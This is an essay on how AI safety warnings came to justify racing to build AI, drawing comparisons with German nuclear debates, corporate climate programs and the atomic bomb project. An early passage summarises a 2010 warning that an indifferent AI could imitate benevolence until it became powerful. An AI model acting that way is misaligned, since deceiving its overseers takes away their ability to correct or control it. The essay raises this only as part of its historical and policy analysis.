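# How AI safety ideas come to serve the ends they were meant to prevent

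## What AI safety ideas first asked for, and how to tell when one has been reversed

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Existential safety, one part of it, deals with the worst cases: human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control to machines more capable than people. The field grew out of a small literature of the early 2000s, and since about 2014 its vocabulary has spread to companies, funders and governments. Some of its ideas have been used to argue for actions that look like the opposite of what their authors wanted, such as building advanced AI sooner, marketing it, or beating a rival state to it. Whether a case is a reversal depends on what the authors originally asked for, and their advice was less tidy than later retellings suggest.

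### The warning about superintelligence

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the path from such speculation to the more formal work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in the 2000s.

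In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to working out how to give such an AI good goals.

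The advice had settled by the time Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) published *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that a machine indifferent to people could pursue its own goal by taking the energy and materials they need to live, and that it might imitate benevolence until it was powerful. Their main remedy was to promote "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent motives that stay stable while the machine improves itself. They also wanted international cooperation and ways to avoid an arms race that might be won by the competitor "most willing to trade off safety measures for speed". They did not ask for a ban because they thought the benefits and competitive advantages of AI would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. Only in 2023 did MIRI change its position and begin to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human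 AI. It had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time, and the public had taken the warning more seriously than it expected.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) warned about the dangers of superintelligence but recommended developing it "with great care, as soon as possible". Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Such a system might be unstoppable, so he argued that its makers had to give it philanthropic goals from the start. A well-meaning team could blunder and produce a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories, or the creators could build it to serve only themselves. He still favored building it soon because he thought somebody would probably do so eventually, and because it could then protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with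 advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both risks in turn.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also proposed a "common good principle", according to *Superintelligence 28*, a summary of the book's passage on collaboration. Under this principle, people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He wanted collaboration to begin early, while nobody yet knew who stood to gain most.

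### Alignment, thresholds and a public goal

"Alignment" began as a name for the technical half of this programme. In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a system's objective might not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race" (quoted in Taylor et al., 2016). That December, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, in which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set three problems: how to make an agent reliably pursue the goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct mistakes in its initial version. In a footnote, they suggested that "aligned with the interests of sentient beings" might be the more careful wording, since they did not want to help humans at the expense of animals or sentient machines.

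The agenda also argued that alignment research had to start early, even if smarter-than-human AI was decades away, because an aligned system would need theoretical groundwork beyond what a misaligned one required. Alignment in this sense was a condition for trusting a machine with power.

The capability threshold is a newer idea. A developer names a level of dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The strict version adds a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the safeguards are not ready. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates AI companies' move toward such rules, called Responsible Scaling Policies, to 2023, when others called for an outright pause. Unlike a general call to stop, a threshold permits work below it, so a company that keeps building under such a policy is following the idea until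 it crosses the threshold without the promised safeguards.

Also in 2023, safety became a stated goal of public policy. Hundreds of scientists and public figures, including the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, and Britain and the United States set up AI Safety Institutes. The one-sentence statement called for no specific action, so a signatory could take it as a case for strict regulation or for keeping careful developers ahead.

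### Four ways an idea can change

Ideas rarely stay as their authors left them, and most changes are not reversals. Four kinds need separate names.

Dilution broadens an idea until it no longer requires anything in particular. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes an influential 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that described the field's concern as "unintended and harmful behavior" resulting from the poor design of real-world AI systems. That description covers a clumsy household robot as well as a superintelligence. It still includes the older warning, but a researcher can now spend a career on AI safety without addressing that warning.

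A term narrows when it keeps only the part of its meaning that an institution can use. "Alignment" has often come to mean making a model behave as its users and developers wish. Even in a history of existential safety, Burden et al. count a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of "a particular entity", which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By that definition, a superintelligence that serves only its owners is aligned, although Bostrom listed such a machine as a failure in 2003.

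Decoupling happens when an organization stops following a policy but leaves its wording unchanged. Suppose a company's published policy requires it to finish tests for dangerous abilities before every release. Its managers decouple the policy from their decisions if they launch on schedule with the tests half done and keep the policy on the website.

An idea has been inverted when someone uses it to justify an action that its originators used it to oppose. The standard AI example is the argument that because superintelligence could kill everyone, responsible people must build it before irresponsible people do. Yudkowsky and Soares now reject this argument outright. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, on the companion site to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that a builder's good intentions do nothing to give the machine good goals: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by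 whoever's standing closest."

One kind of change can lead to another. For example, once "aligned" means obedient to the maker, success at alignment becomes a reason to give the maker's system more power, whatever the maker wants to do with it.

### A test for inversion

Four questions separate inversion from its milder relatives, and from plain disagreement.

1. **Advice.** What did the originator recommend, in a text with a date?
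2. **Action.** What did the later actor do, as distinct from what the actor announced?
3. **Reason.** Did the actor cite the idea as a reason for the action?
4. **Effect.** Did the idea change the action, or only supply words for it?

An actor has inverted an idea as an argument when they cite it to support an action it advised against. The answer to the question about effect shows whether the inversion changed what happened.

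Whether someone is following an originator's advice depends on the date, because originators change their views. Somebody who set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible was doing what Yudkowsky wanted at the time. In 2010, the same person would have been ignoring his warning about an arms race, but not his hope that somebody would build a friendly machine. After 2023, they would have been going completely against MIRI's advice.

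*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers when to launch superintelligence from the standpoint of people now alive. Its simplest model assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if it arrives safely and holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. When waiting for safety research can lower the risk, many versions of the model favour moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

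The result depends heavily on whose lives count. Bostrom left future generations out of the calculation, and he noted in the same paper that his 2003 work had shown how even very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations are counted. When he posted the paper online, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned readers that an all-things-considered answer would need factors it did not cover. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless read it as a case for accelerationism, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström may be right about the merits, but his objection is to Bostrom's own argument. A company that cites Bostrom for speed, and keeps the care and the pause, has not reversed Bostrom's idea.

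Requiring that the safety idea be cited as a reason also excludes many cases. A firm that races for profit and never mentions superintelligence has ignored the warning, which is common and needs no special theory to explain.

Effect is the hardest of the four to establish. Public documents can usually settle the other three, but showing effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the same people, with the same money and rivals, had never encountered the idea. A sincere believer and an opportunist can issue identical press releases, since either can easily give a noble reason. A founder may also want to save the world, get rich and do interesting work, and not know which of these motives would have been enough alone.

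In the comments on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), one commenter separates Yudkowsky's plan to build a friendly AI from his efforts to publicize the importance of superintelligence. The commenter, who admits to arguing partly as devil's advocate and to not having been there at the time, doubts that the plan sped anyone up, because DeepMind took a very different technical direction and its founder probably expected MIRI to fail. In the commenter's view, the publicity plausibly shortened the time to superintelligence, but it also helped create the field of alignment. There is little evidence to test these judgements, which rest on guesses about what other people were thinking.

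The originators' own reasoning makes it harder to show that their warning influenced what happened. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that superintelligence "will likely be developed sooner or later". If so, somebody would build it even without the warning, and citing the warning could change only who builds it, when, and how carefully. Those differences may be large, but they are easier to claim than to measure. Evidence that the idea influenced a decision could include private papers from before the decision, a sacrifice of money or speed that commercial interest cannot explain, or a change of course after the idea arrived while the incentives stayed the same. Without such evidence, we can conclude only that an actor used the argument.

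### Is "reversal" a fair charge?

Scholars of social movements use "co-optation" to mean appropriating people and ideas for agendas they were not meant to serve. In *The inner struggle*, Guevara Fino (2025) reports that some of these scholars distrust the word. They object that it introduces a vague standard of authenticity and judges activists morally, in categories remote from the activists' own experience of politics, and they would rather keep morality and politics apart. Guevara Fino keeps the concept, arguing that activists themselves experience co-optation in moral terms and hold people responsible for it. He proposes to study "moral authenticity", the importance people attach to acting as the kind of person they aspire to be.

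Much of the complaint no longer applies if we look for inversions by comparing an action with a dated, written recommendation instead of with an idea's authentic meaning. We then don't have to decide what the idea truly means or whether the person citing it is a hypocrite. Finding an inversion also doesn't imply that the later actor was wrong. Yudkowsky, for example, reversed his own advice from 2000 and regards the change as the correction of a mistake.

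The test still requires someone to judge whose text counts as the origin, and when a writer has changed their mind, the choice of year can decide the verdict. Comparing documents also cannot answer the question that interests Guevara Fino, which is whether a researcher who joined a laboratory out of fear of AI, and now helps to build it faster, feels faithful to that fear or feels that the job has consumed it.

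The other objection concerns the word "safety" itself. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus on what counts as AI safety research, and they distinguish three conceptions of the field. The Safety Conception, which they defend, includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so work on bias and privacy counts as well as work on extinction. The Catastrophic Conception deals mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, which would exclude much of the theory about superintelligence. They argue that many researchers say they hold the broad view but follow a narrower one in their work.

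They favor a broad field partly because a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions as a result of the text it learned from, so a boundary between social and catastrophic harms divides a single problem. They also warn that if "safety" refers only to future catastrophes, developers can talk about it while resisting effective regulation, a form of safetywashing. They answer the worry that a broad field would neglect extinction by saying that work on extinction would have to compete on its merits, and they suspect it would not win. Anyone persuaded by Yudkowsky's warning will reject that suspicion, and no definition of the field can settle the disagreement.

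If they are right, nobody can show that a company or government has betrayed "AI safety" as such. But the test always measures conduct against a particular recommendation, such as the 2010 call to avoid an arms race or a developer's promise to pause. An official who cites the extinction statement to justify funding research on biased hiring software has applied it far beyond its purpose but has not reversed it.

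A charge of inversion fails when an actor invokes safety in general and names no source. There is no advice to compare with the action, and a critic can pick whichever conception of safety makes the actor look guilty. A charge of dilution or narrowing may still hold, but it also needs a starting point. Harding and Kirk-Giannini supply a partial one, since by their own account the catastrophic reading is as old as the phrase "AI safety".

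## How ideas were reversed in nuclear power, climate policy and the atomic bomb project

The closest study of how an idea is reversed concerns German nuclear power. In 2000 the German government agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear energy, and the phase-out became law in 2002. A different government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but Germany returned to the phase-out after the meltdown at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Supporters of the first phase-out and supporters of the extension both used security as an argument. In *Hostile Frame Takeover*, Bohn, Lohmeyer and colleagues (2021) set out to explain how the same word came to be used to support opposite policies.

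### "Security" in the German nuclear debate

Sociologists call a shared way of describing a problem a frame. A frame implies who is at fault and what people should do. Most research on frames studies contests between rival descriptions, such as nuclear power as progress and nuclear power as a menace. Bohn and colleagues instead studied a fight over the meaning of a single "master frame", one so widely accepted that all sides use it. In what they call frame co-optation, opponents take over a frame and use it to support the contrary action. German made this easier because *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, so a speaker could move from the safety of a reactor to the security of the electricity supply without changing the word.

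The researchers studied German media coverage of nuclear energy from 1995 to 2016. They first ran a topic model, an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur in the same articles into topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. Security was the dominant theme, with more than 30 per cent of the coverage. From the articles in which security topics made up at least half of the content, they drew a random tenth, or 545 articles. Two of the researchers read these and coded them by hand, without a fixed list of categories, to see what meaning each actor gave to security.

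In the years around the first phase-out, people mostly cited security as a reason to close reactors. Environmental groups, the Social Democrats and the Greens kept to the themes of meltdowns and nuclear waste throughout. After the phase-out decision, the nuclear industry and the Conservatives began to use the word "security" too, and by 2010 their use of it dominated the coverage. The 2021 paper groups what the industry and the Conservatives did into "broadening" and "reversing". The researchers' abstract, published by the University of Oslo, divides the same process into five steps.

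The phase-out had apparently settled the question of what security requires. Supporters of nuclear power first worked to reopen it by attacking their opponents' credibility and calling for a new debate. For this, they didn't yet need to convince anyone that reactors were safe.

Nuclear power's supporters then raised new problems, arguing that Germany also needed a predictable energy supply, growth and jobs, and protection from catastrophic climate change. These were real concerns, and a country that closes its reactors has to replace the electricity they produced.

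In the third step, supporters of nuclear energy used the conflicts that the second step had created between different kinds of security. As long as security meant freedom from meltdowns and waste, closing a reactor could only increase it. Once security also covered emissions and supply, closing a reactor could reduce it, for example if a coal plant made up the lost power.

That let the pro-nuclear side build alliances around the meanings it favored. People who worried about the climate or electricity bills could support keeping the reactors running longer without liking the nuclear industry. Finally, the pro-nuclear side dropped the old meaning, or at least played it down until the danger of an accident was one consideration among several. Nuclear power, once the main security risk in the debate, now appeared as a guarantor of a safe climate and a reliable supply.

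The journal version, also titled *Hostile Frame Takeover* (Bohn, Lohmeyer and colleagues, 2026), covers three decades of debate and renames the steps "perforating, camouflaging, infiltrating, and overwriting". The first and last seem to match the earlier steps of making the frame porous and dropping its old meaning. "Camouflaging" makes explicit what the earlier list implied: the new users have a reason to make the frame's change of direction hard to notice, because they want it to keep its appeal.

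The study is good evidence of who used the word, when, and for what, but much weaker evidence that the change of meaning caused the 2010 extension. The Conservatives and the Free Democrats, who both wanted to keep the reactors running longer, won the 2009 federal election and might have passed the extension whatever words they used. The new talk of security may have made the decision less politically damaging, but the decision depended on votes. The 2021 paper also gives no figure for how often the two coders agreed, which matters because they had to judge what speakers meant by a word.

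Arguably, the pro-nuclear side also applied the idea of security fairly. Coal plants kill people through air pollution even in a year without accidents, so a person who cares about safety can reasonably conclude that a reactor is safer. The industry took the value behind the activists' advice and applied it to other dangers. It did not argue that reactors should stay open *because* they can melt down. Frame co-optation is therefore a looser charge than inversion. The argument for being the first to build superintelligence goes further, since it makes the original danger the reason for the action.

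The takeover was also short-lived as policy. The old meaning had evidently survived well enough for the Fukushima accident to bring it back. Within months of the accident, the same chancellor who had extended the reactors' lives decided to close them, and the last three shut down in April 2023.

### Climate change as business as usual

In Germany, the people who changed the idea had opposed it from the start, but *An Inconvenient Truth* (2017) describes a change made in large part by employees who took the idea seriously. The management scholars Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg followed five large corporations in Australia from 2005 to 2015 and found three stages by which a demand for drastic change became, in their phrase, "business as usual".

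In the first stage, framing, executives presented climate change as a strategic matter for the company, with risks to manage and chances to innovate and lead. This got the subject discussed in the boardroom, but it left out the possibility that the company should do less of what it made money from. In the second stage, localizing, managers turned the general concern into projects that suited their company, such as saving energy, selling greener products and involving staff. They defended these projects with measures the company already valued, including costs saved and products sold. In the third stage, normalizing, the projects conflicted with the demand for profit, and the company cut them back or merged them into a broader program with fewer specific commitments.

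One of the five was an insurer, whose claims rise with storms and floods. Its leaders first treated climate change as central to the business, and its staff built programs on that premise. Then the company's finances worsened, new management wanted to get back to basics, and the climate work came to be seen as something for better times. The insurer still faced the physical risk, but the programs had been justified as good for business, so little protected them once managers decided they weren't.

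Wright and Nyberg argue that criticism contributed to this process. Critics repeatedly exposed the gap between what the climate required and what the company needed to earn, and managers adjusted their programs in response. Each adjustment had to satisfy people inside the company as well as outside it, and over time the adjustments favored the market.

By the definitions used so far, this is mainly narrowing. The insurer did not cite climate change as a reason to insure more coal mines, and a company that uses less electricity has done a small part of what climate scientists asked for. Five case studies also can't show how much the language mattered. Australia introduced a price on carbon in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, so the financial reasons for corporate climate work changed during the same years as the language.

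### The atomic bomb after the German threat

The physicists who warned about a German atomic bomb were also the first to ask for an American one. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, tried early in 1939 to persuade other physicists to keep their results on uranium secret so that Germany could not use them. When that failed, he helped draft the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August. In it, they warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and pointed out that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. They asked the government to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and speed up the experiments.

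So the American project did not reverse Szilard's advice when it began. Roosevelt first responded to that advice by setting up a small committee, and the crash program started only after British physicists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) wrote that the scientists had feared Germany might attack the United States with atomic bombs, and that America's "only defense might lie in a counterattack by the same means". On this account the bomb was a deterrent, and the reason for building it depended on a German threat that could change.

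The threat of a German bomb receded well before the American bomb was ready, though scientists learned this at different times. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They apparently made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not believe the little they were told. According to the CERN Courier, the fear of a German bomb faded during 1944 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb. By then, many scientists had begun to fear a nuclear arms race after the war. Yet few of them asked whether they should continue, although it was common knowledge among them that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

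Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos. His memoir, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, but he stayed for most of the year. *Joseph Rotblat*, a text about his life, includes his explanation that he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up their project long before, he resigned, and he left before Christmas.

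Rotblat published this story in 1985, four decades later, and conceded that he might not have Groves's exact words. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the familiar account of Rotblat leaving purely out of ethical conviction is too simple. Groves's part in the story is easier to believe, because he said much the same under oath. At the 1954 security hearing of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, Groves testified that from about two weeks after he took charge, he had regarded Russia as the enemy and run the project on that basis. He therefore still had a reason to build the bomb after Rotblat's no longer applied.

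The organized objections came in 1945, after Germany's defeat. In June a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. The committee recalled that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the weapon so fast. It argued that if the United States used the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan, it would lose the trust it needed for international control of atomic weapons and would set off an arms race. The committee proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

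Szilard then wrote his petition. He sent an early version to colleagues at other sites with a cover letter, dated July 4, 1945, in which he said that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He reminded them that people widely condemned ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and said that the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence. Szilard and 69 co-signers in Chicago signed the final version of July 17. They made a limited request. In the passage that *The Atomic Bomb* reprints, they ask the president not to use the bomb unless he has published detailed terms for Japan and Japan has knowingly refused to surrender. Even then, they ask him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*, neither the president nor the secretary of war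 saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The originators' advice in 1945 was clear, and the government acted against it. But President Truman justified Hiroshima as a way to shorten the war and save American lives, not as a response to the danger of a German bomb, which had passed by August 1945. Under the four-question test this is not an inversion, because nobody cited Szilard's fear as a reason for the attack. That fear had helped to start the project, but by the time it was gone the project had laboratories, a budget of about two billion dollars and a commander with other plans for the bomb.

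### Takeover and drift

In the German and American cases, the people who changed the idea started with different aims. German power companies wanted to keep their reactors running before they talked about climate security. The order of events is evidence of a deliberate takeover, because the goal comes before the borrowed argument. With drift, people start out acting on the idea and keep working as their reason weakens or the facts change. Most of the scientists at Los Alamos seem to fit this description, but Groves fits it badly, since by his own testimony his purpose hardly changed. One project can involve both takeover and drift, and an observer who looks only at the result can't tell which occurred.

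*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) explains the history of the bomb without requiring a takeover. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, sets out two parts of the argument, the first of which is a problem of timing called the Collingridge dilemma. When the bomb was new, many scientists and politicians wanted international control or even a world government, but they could not agree with others on how grave the threat was. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people saw the danger, governments had built their defenses around the weapon and would have found it very hard to give up.

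The second part concerns who bears the risk. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make the destruction far greater if deterrence ever failed. The chance of failure in any one year may be low, so the people alive now get most of the benefit and leave much of the expected harm to later generations and other countries. Each new generation is then tempted to make the same trade. Surveys fit this pattern, since many Americans and Russians have said that nuclear war could well kill them, but few name it among their country's biggest problems. Politicians with short terms in office also have little reason to treat it as one.

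The lock-in argument explains why countries kept the bomb better than it explains why scientists kept working on it in 1944, when there was no settled system of deterrence to defend. Secrecy, the momentum of a large technical project and the war with Japan explain their decision more directly. But the argument does show that a reversal can require little deception, because everyone involved can describe the danger accurately and still find that stopping this year would be worse for them than continuing.

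Takeover and drift also call for different responses. Opponents can answer a takeover in public by pointing out that the word has changed its meaning. This doesn't work against drift, because nobody has made a new argument to rebut. The Manhattan Project as a whole did not make its work conditional on the existence of a German project, but Rotblat did, so he was able to leave when that condition failed.

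### What makes a reversal easier

In research on social movements, the sociologist Alexa Trumpy's *Subject to Negotiation* (2008) treats co-optation as a company's ability to bring its challengers' interests into line with its own goals. This places the mechanism in the relationship between the two sides, whereas the frame researchers place it in language. A company can give activists meetings, recognition or a partial concession, and activists who come to value these things have a reason to ask for less. A successful reform also ends with the two sides in agreement, so telling it apart from co-optation requires checking whether the company or the activists changed their position.

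Maria Stratigaki's *The Cooptation of Gender Concepts in EU Policies* (2004) describes how a feminist idea changed when it entered a new institution. Advocates of equality brought the phrase "reconciliation of work and family life" into European policy to encourage men and women to share domestic work. In the 1990s the phrase became part of the European Employment Strategy, which aimed to get more people into jobs, and it came to support flexible forms of employment. A woman who took a part-time job now counted as a success for the policy, even if she still did all the housework.

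The officials had a different job to do, and they kept the part of the concept that helped them do it. They did not need to oppose equality. The insurer's managers in Australia were in much the same position. In both cases the originators needed the institution's money or authority to get anything done, which gave the institution a say in what the idea meant. A broad, popular word such as "security" or "reconciliation" makes this easier, because people can change what it refers to without arguing against it.

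Cooperation with a powerful institution does not always end this way, and sometimes the institution is the one that changes. At the Sydney Olympics in 2000, Greenpeace protested against Coca-Cola's use of refrigerants that warm the climate. *Chilling With Greenpeace, From the Inside Out* (Hartman and Stafford, 2006) describes how the group worked with the sponsors of the Games while also confronting them. This arrangement gave the sponsors many chances to co-opt Greenpeace, but *Good Cop/Bad Cop Goes Green* (Begley) reports that Coca-Cola, Pepsi and Unilever all later developed the alternative cooling technology, known as Greenfreeze, for their machines. Unilever alone had put two million of the new ice-cream coolers into use.

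One likely reason is that Greenpeace had asked for something specific. Anyone can check which chemical is in a refrigerator, so a company could not easily claim to have met the demand while doing something else. Greenpeace also kept protesting while it cooperated, so it depended less on the companies' goodwill. The demand was also cheap to meet, since a company can change its coolers and go on selling the same drinks. A campaign for Coca-Cola to sell fewer drinks might have ended like the insurer's climate program, even if it had been precisely worded.

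### The problem of selected cases

We can't tell from these cases how common reversals are, because researchers chose most of them for their reversals. Bohn and colleagues chose the German debate for its "striking reversal" of the phase-out. Wright and Nyberg chose companies that were already active on climate change, and unusually ambitious companies are likely to become more ordinary over ten years for many reasons. Historians keep studying Los Alamos because of how the bomb project ended.

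Choosing cases by their outcome also makes it hard to identify causes. Suppose that 80 of 100 influential warnings use a broad word such as "security" and the other 20 use a precise one, and that opponents reverse 8 of the 80 and 2 of the 20. A researcher who studies only the ten reversals will find a broad word in 80 per cent of them and may well conclude that broad words invite reversal. But opponents reversed 10 per cent of each group, which the researcher can discover only by also studying the 90 warnings that kept their direction.

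The political scientist Barbara Geddes demonstrated the problem in 1990. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, noticed that their governments repressed labor unions, and inferred that repression helped growth. When Geddes examined many more developing countries, the relationship largely disappeared. Like that inference, the conditions in the previous pages, including broad words and dependence on a host institution, are plausible but come from too few cases to count as established causes.

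Some well-known warnings had roughly the effect they were meant to have. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers resisted, but governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals and later to phase them out. Cases like this seldom appear in studies of co-optation, because they involve no betrayal to explain. Even in this case, industry replaced many of the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. These were the refrigerants Greenpeace was protesting about in Sydney.

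The German study partly avoids the problem because it covers 22 years, including periods when security kept its original meaning. This allows a comparison within one country, but only for one frame. Estimating how often warnings are reversed would require choosing a set of warnings without regard to their outcomes, such as every recommendation published in one field in one decade, and tracing them all.

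## How warnings about AI became reasons to build it first

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI laboratories, all believed that advanced AI might be disastrous, yet set out to build it. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people, calls this a paradox at the heart of the industry. The founders justified their decision with a four-step argument.

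1. AI will become extremely powerful and may be disastrous.
2. Nobody can stop its development.
3. If careful people hold back, someone careless may get there first.
4. So careful people should build it.

The originators supplied the first three steps. They expected somebody to build superintelligence eventually, doubted that a treaty could prevent it, and feared that the least careful competitor would win. They also supplied part of the fourth step, since Bostrom wanted superintelligence soon and Yudkowsky hoped to build a friendly one.

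The founders added the assumptions that they were the careful people and that a new laboratory could take the lead from a careless one without making the race much worse. The originators had proposed cooperation as the answer to a careless competitor, and they did not advise worried people to start rival companies.

### DeepMind's first investor

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, was trying to start a company in London with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything a human brain can do, but few investors were interested. Legg knew the people who worried about superintelligence. He took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. This account comes from millicosm's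 *Book Review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. Metz and colleagues also report the introduction to Thiel and put the investment that followed at £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million.

Mallaby said in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Hassabis had no plan B, because nobody but Thiel was "crazy enough" to back an AI startup so far from having a product. That suggests the introduction to Thiel mattered a great deal, though Hassabis might have reached him without help. He had spent a year preparing for the meeting, and Mallaby left Yudkowsky out of the story in that interview. He said Hassabis met Thiel at the conference, got him talking about chess and went to his house the next day. Either way, Hassabis found his money at a gathering of people who took superintelligence seriously,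 and in 2010 there were few other places to look.

The warning therefore helped DeepMind more by bringing people together than by persuading anyone to build AI. Hassabis had wanted to build it since his teens. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders did believe that they were well placed to protect the world because they understood the risks. Suleyman saw no contradiction between recognizing those risks and building AI. He said the goal with such technologies "is not to eliminate them or pause their development" but to reduce the harm.

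This answer is reasonable for 2010. DeepMind had no serious rival to race against, and the originators had not asked anyone to refrain from building AI. Hassabis also hoped to bring the best developers together in a single project, according to *Book review*, a 2026 review of Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong. That plan is close to the collaboration Bostrom recommended, which makes DeepMind a weak example of inversion.

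A single project could work only if nobody started a second one. Elon Musk did start one, and Hassabis had helped to interest him in AI. Around 2012 the two had lunch, and Musk explained that he planned to settle Mars partly as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow people there. Musk had not thought of this and was speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology, and later tried to buy the company. Google bought it instead, in 2014, for about $650 million.

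### OpenAI's founding emails

For OpenAI there is evidence from before the decision, because Musk's later lawsuit against his co-founder Sam Altman made many of their private emails public. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the court's copy of an email sent to Musk on May 25, 2015 by Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers, pay them like startup employees and hold the technology for the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

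Altman's three sentences contain nearly the whole argument, except for the danger, which both men already accepted. Three months earlier, he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

A longer collection, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, shows how the plan developed. On June 24 Altman proposed that the mission should be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He and Musk had also discussed a public letter calling for regulation, which Altman thought he should release only after the laboratory was under way. Musk agreed with everything. They therefore put starting the laboratory ahead of publicly calling for regulation, although Altman had promised in May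 that the project would support all regulation.

OpenAI launched in December 2015, promising openness. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court record warned Musk that publishing AI research freely might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk that the lab could share less as it came closer to building AI. Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed.

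By February Musk was preoccupied with DeepMind. On the 19th he guessed that its chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. He thought it far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, and he wanted OpenAI to feel "a high sense of urgency". Two days later, when Greg Brockman, another co-founder, asked how much to offer new researchers, Musk told him to go higher. He wrote that without the best people in the world OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind", and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

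In these emails Musk worries mainly about who will control AI, and much less about AI that nobody can control. A second laboratory is a plausible remedy for a monopoly, but it doesn't make an uncontrollable machine easier to control, and it gives both laboratories a reason to hurry. Bostrom had warned of both dangers in 2003, and OpenAI's founders built their plan around the danger of monopoly, which a competitor could reduce.

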